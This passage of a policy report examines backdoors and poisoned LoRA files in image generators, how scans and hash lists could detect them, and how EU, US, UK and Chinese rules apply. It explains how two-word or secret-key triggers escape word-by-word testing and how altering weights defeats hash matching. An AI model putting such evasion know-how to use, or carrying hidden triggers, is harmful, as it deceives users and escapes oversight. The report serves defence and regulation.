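A site could instead test what a LoRA does by generating five pictures for each of 1,000 common words and looking for content that the prompts hadn't requested. At two seconds per picture, this would take just under three hours per file. Forty graphics cards could check a site's 10,000 most popular files in about a month, which a large company could afford. The test would probably find PoisonLoRA's hijacked words, because those attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time.

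A search that tests one word at a time would miss a two-word trigger. A list of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would take one graphics card 58 days per file. This kind of search also wouldn't find a secret key.

### Labels on generated pictures

Content Credentials apply similar cryptography to pictures. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The software that makes or edits a picture attaches a signed record of what it did, tied to the picture by a hash. The record can label the picture as AI-generated. A screenshot does not keep the record, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

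Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, and requires organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes. These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on the subject, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

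A correct label tells viewers that a machine made the picture, but not who chose what is in it. The picture of the bald president in a red tie would carry the same label as a picture from the clean model. In terms of probability,

P(tampered | label) / P(clean | label) = [P(label | tampered) / P(label | clean)] · P(tampered) / P(clean)

If every picture a model generates is labeled as AI-made, the label is equally likely whether or not someone tampered with the model, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of tampering. The label may not protect viewers in other ways either, since AlDahoul and colleagues found that AI-generated faces influenced people just as much when they knew the faces were AI-generated.

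A fuller record would help more. If it included hashes of the model and any LoRAs, an investigator who found a poisoned file could trace the pictures made with it. If it also included the prompt as the image model received it, users could see what the provider had added to their request. Article 50 requires neither, and many people wouldn't want their prompts attached to every picture they share.

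The duty to mark pictures applies unevenly to open models. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's guidelines as leaving open-source systems fully subject to Article 50. But another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the article covers working systems and doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models on their own. Model makers may leave marking to whoever builds a system on top, although the Commission encourages them to build it in. The first draft of the code of practice suggested that open-weight models carry a mark in their weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Tests on watermarks suggest that some such marks would survive further training and others wouldn't.

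### Poisoning and manipulation in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act mentions poisoning by name and requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most attacks on image generators involve this kind of manipulation, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

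Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary image generator isn't a high-risk system. Systems intended to influence elections are high-risk, but the act defines intended purpose largely by the provider's own instructions, advertising and documentation, where no provider would disclose secret propaganda. Article 15 may matter more to people who train other systems on generated pictures. It would require a company that trained a medical classifier this way to guard against the kind of backdoor that Lu and colleagues passed from a generator to a classifier.

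Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and has applied since February 2025. An authority has to establish several things:

- The technique is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
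- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A LoRA that puts phishing addresses into pictures could meet all of these conditions, because a victim who follows the address and loses money has made an identifiable decision. A backdoor that produces pictures of a president in a red tie would probably fail the third condition, since nobody has shown that such pictures change votes.

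Since 2 December 2026, a new part of Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual pictures of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban also covers systems that weren't built to generate such material if they foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) lists output filters among the possible safeguards.

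This may be the rule with the most practical effect on hidden functions in image models. A filter that checks finished pictures doesn't need to know the trigger, so a hosted service that used one to comply would also block much of what a secret-key backdoor is meant to produce. The filter wouldn't stop pictures outside the ban, such as nude pictures of invented adults or violent scenes. The ban doesn't cover accidental generation, so someone whose tampered model unexpectedly produced a forbidden picture wouldn't be breaking it.

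The EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover people who upload LoRAs. Its obligations for providers start when they supply a system "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. An agency that hid a client's logo in a LoRA would probably be acting commercially, but a propagandist who posed as a hobbyist might not be. In either case, a LoRA isn't a working AI system. Separate rules for general-purpose models require some makers of open generators to publish a summary of their training content. The summary would name the sources of the data, but it would not show that 1,000 of 100 million pictures were poisoned. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which is far more than 25 minutes of LoRA training uses.

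### Standards and rules outside the AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently updated in 2025, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Nightshade would count as an attempt to make a model unusable, a planted slant as a violation of the model's integrity, and a LoRA that produces forbidden pictures when given a secret key as enabling misuse. The shared vocabulary helps people write contracts and compare defences, but the taxonomy isn't binding. It covers only attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a provider that slants its own generator.

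NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists risks and suggests voluntary actions. It covers third-party components, content provenance and incident disclosure.

The British government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is more specific about poisoning. The European standards body ETSI has since turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard. Under the code, developers who use public training data should document where and how they obtained it, because they may discover the poison only after training. They should also release hashes of model components so that others can verify them, and log changes to system prompts. Following this advice could let a developer trace a backdoor to its source, but wouldn't prevent one. The code nominally covers individuals and open-source models, but it is voluntary.

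China has binding rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services make providers responsible for lawful and accurate training data. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, and websites that distribute content must check for the hidden labels. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, since succeeded by a national standard, requires human reviewers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% of which must pass.

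Reviewing a sample of 4,000 pictures would probably miss a targeted poison. If 1,000 of 100 million pictures are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 4%. Reviewers would also have to recognise the poisoned picture, and even then they could still approve the dataset.

The table shows whom each of these rules reaches.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Developer of an open-weight generator | Uploader of a LoRA | Site that runs shared models online |
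|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, defences against poisoning | Binding from December 2027 | Only for high-risk systems | No | Only for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Binding | If it supplies a working system commercially | Rarely | Yes |
| AI Act, marking of pictures | Binding | If it supplies a working system | Rarely | Yes |
| NIST taxonomy and profile | Voluntary | Can follow them | Can follow them | Can follow them |
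| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes |
| Chinese rules on data and labels | Binding | If it offers a public service in China | Mostly through the site | If it serves the public in China |

Nearly every rule covers the sites that run models online. These sites also have the computing power to scan files and can withdraw them, so they are the most practical targets for new duties. EU law already requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content, but a LoRA that adds a red tie isn't illegal. The EU's heavier duties, such as assessing risks to elections and paying for an independent audit every year, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

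### Audits and hidden instructions

An auditor can check a hosted service for political slant by comparing how it depicts each side, which doesn't require a clean model. For example, the auditor could ask for pictures of politicians from two parties in the same situations and count how many look unflattering. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, about 350 pictures of each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

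A difference between the two sides' pictures would still need interpretation, because one side's politicians may be older or the difference may come from the web pictures the model learned from. Some services block pictures of politicians entirely. A provider could also give different users different pictures, as in Huang, Jin and colleagues' scenario of gloomier pictures for certain countries, so auditors would have to use ordinary accounts in many places.

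Wu and Bao warn that a breach may be hard to reproduce, because a generator's output varies by chance and with the wording of the prompt. For sponsored content, they propose that the system record which sources contributed to each part of its output, so that regulators can check afterwards. For images, such a record could reveal a sponsor's text or an added instruction, but not a bias in the model's weights, because that bias doesn't come from a separate source at the time of the request.

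Some people want providers to publish the hidden instructions they give hosted generators, since changing these is the easiest way to slant the output. Two incidents show why. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that was plainly wrong. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them.

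In both cases users discovered the change because the results were absurd. A milder instruction might have gone unnoticed for much longer, which is the main reason to publish instructions in advance. But outsiders can't confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use, and the language model that rewrites prompts can itself be biased. Embedding a signed record of the final prompt in each picture would help with both problems.

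### Reporting incidents

Chen and colleagues could report PoisonLoRA only to the sites themselves, which announced no plans to fix it. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, probably far more than the open generators in these experiments needed. A hosted generator that is part of a leading language model may qualify. According to The Brussels Times, its provider must then also assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

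The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A planted political slant might fall under the clause on fundamental rights, but it would not fit the others.

The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter more than formal incident reports when the provider itself is responsible, because an employee may know about an instruction or batch of training data that no outside test would reveal.

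Model-sharing sites could exchange hashes of known poisoned LoRA files, as security companies do with malicious programs. Each site would then detect an exact copy when someone uploaded it. But slightly changing one weight or merging the file with another produces a new hash, so the sites would need to compare the weights themselves to catch altered copies.

### What it would cost open sharing

Strict rules could drive away the people who make open models worth using. Many publish LoRAs as a hobby, under a pseudonym. If they had to prove their identity, document their training images and answer for hidden flaws in the base model, some would stop and others would move to sites with fewer checks. Makers of sexual deepfake models have already moved them to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them.

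Some of this burden is avoidable. Kaggle signs uploads automatically, so uploaders do no extra work, and OpenSSF's format accepts keys that people create themselves, so they don't have to use their legal names. Sites could also check only files that many people use or that appear in paid services. An attacker could avoid these checks by keeping each poisoned file below the usage threshold, but would then reach fewer people.

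Expensive checks may provide little assurance. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. A test will miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the secret trigger. Records of origin don't depend on finding the trigger. They make it harder to alter a trusted model unnoticed, and easier to withdraw a bad one once somebody has found it. The case for these records is convincing for models from known developers, but for a LoRA from an unknown uploader, they mostly help limit the damage afterwards.

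### Who decides what counts as slanted?

Rules against political slant must define neutrality, and governments have a stake in the definition. China's 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Checks that would keep outsiders' propaganda out of a Chinese training set therefore also keep out criticism of the government.

Democracies face a milder version of the problem. A US executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of bias, though supporters of those policies would disagree that they are biased. One government could see the pictures that AlDahoul and colleagues made more inclusive as corrected, while the next could see them as manipulated.

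A rule could avoid much of this by requiring disclosure instead of neutrality. The US order partly takes this approach, since it accepts partisan judgements in a model's output if the user asked for them or can easily find out about them. A provider could then depict any mixture of people, provided it told users about any instruction that changed the mixture. Regulators would check that the disclosure was true without judging whether the mixture was fair.

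Disclosure rules are of little use when the government that enforces them is responsible for the slant. Researchers in other countries could still test the service from outside. If the weights are open, they could also compare a new version with an older one, which is a reason not to make open release too burdensome.
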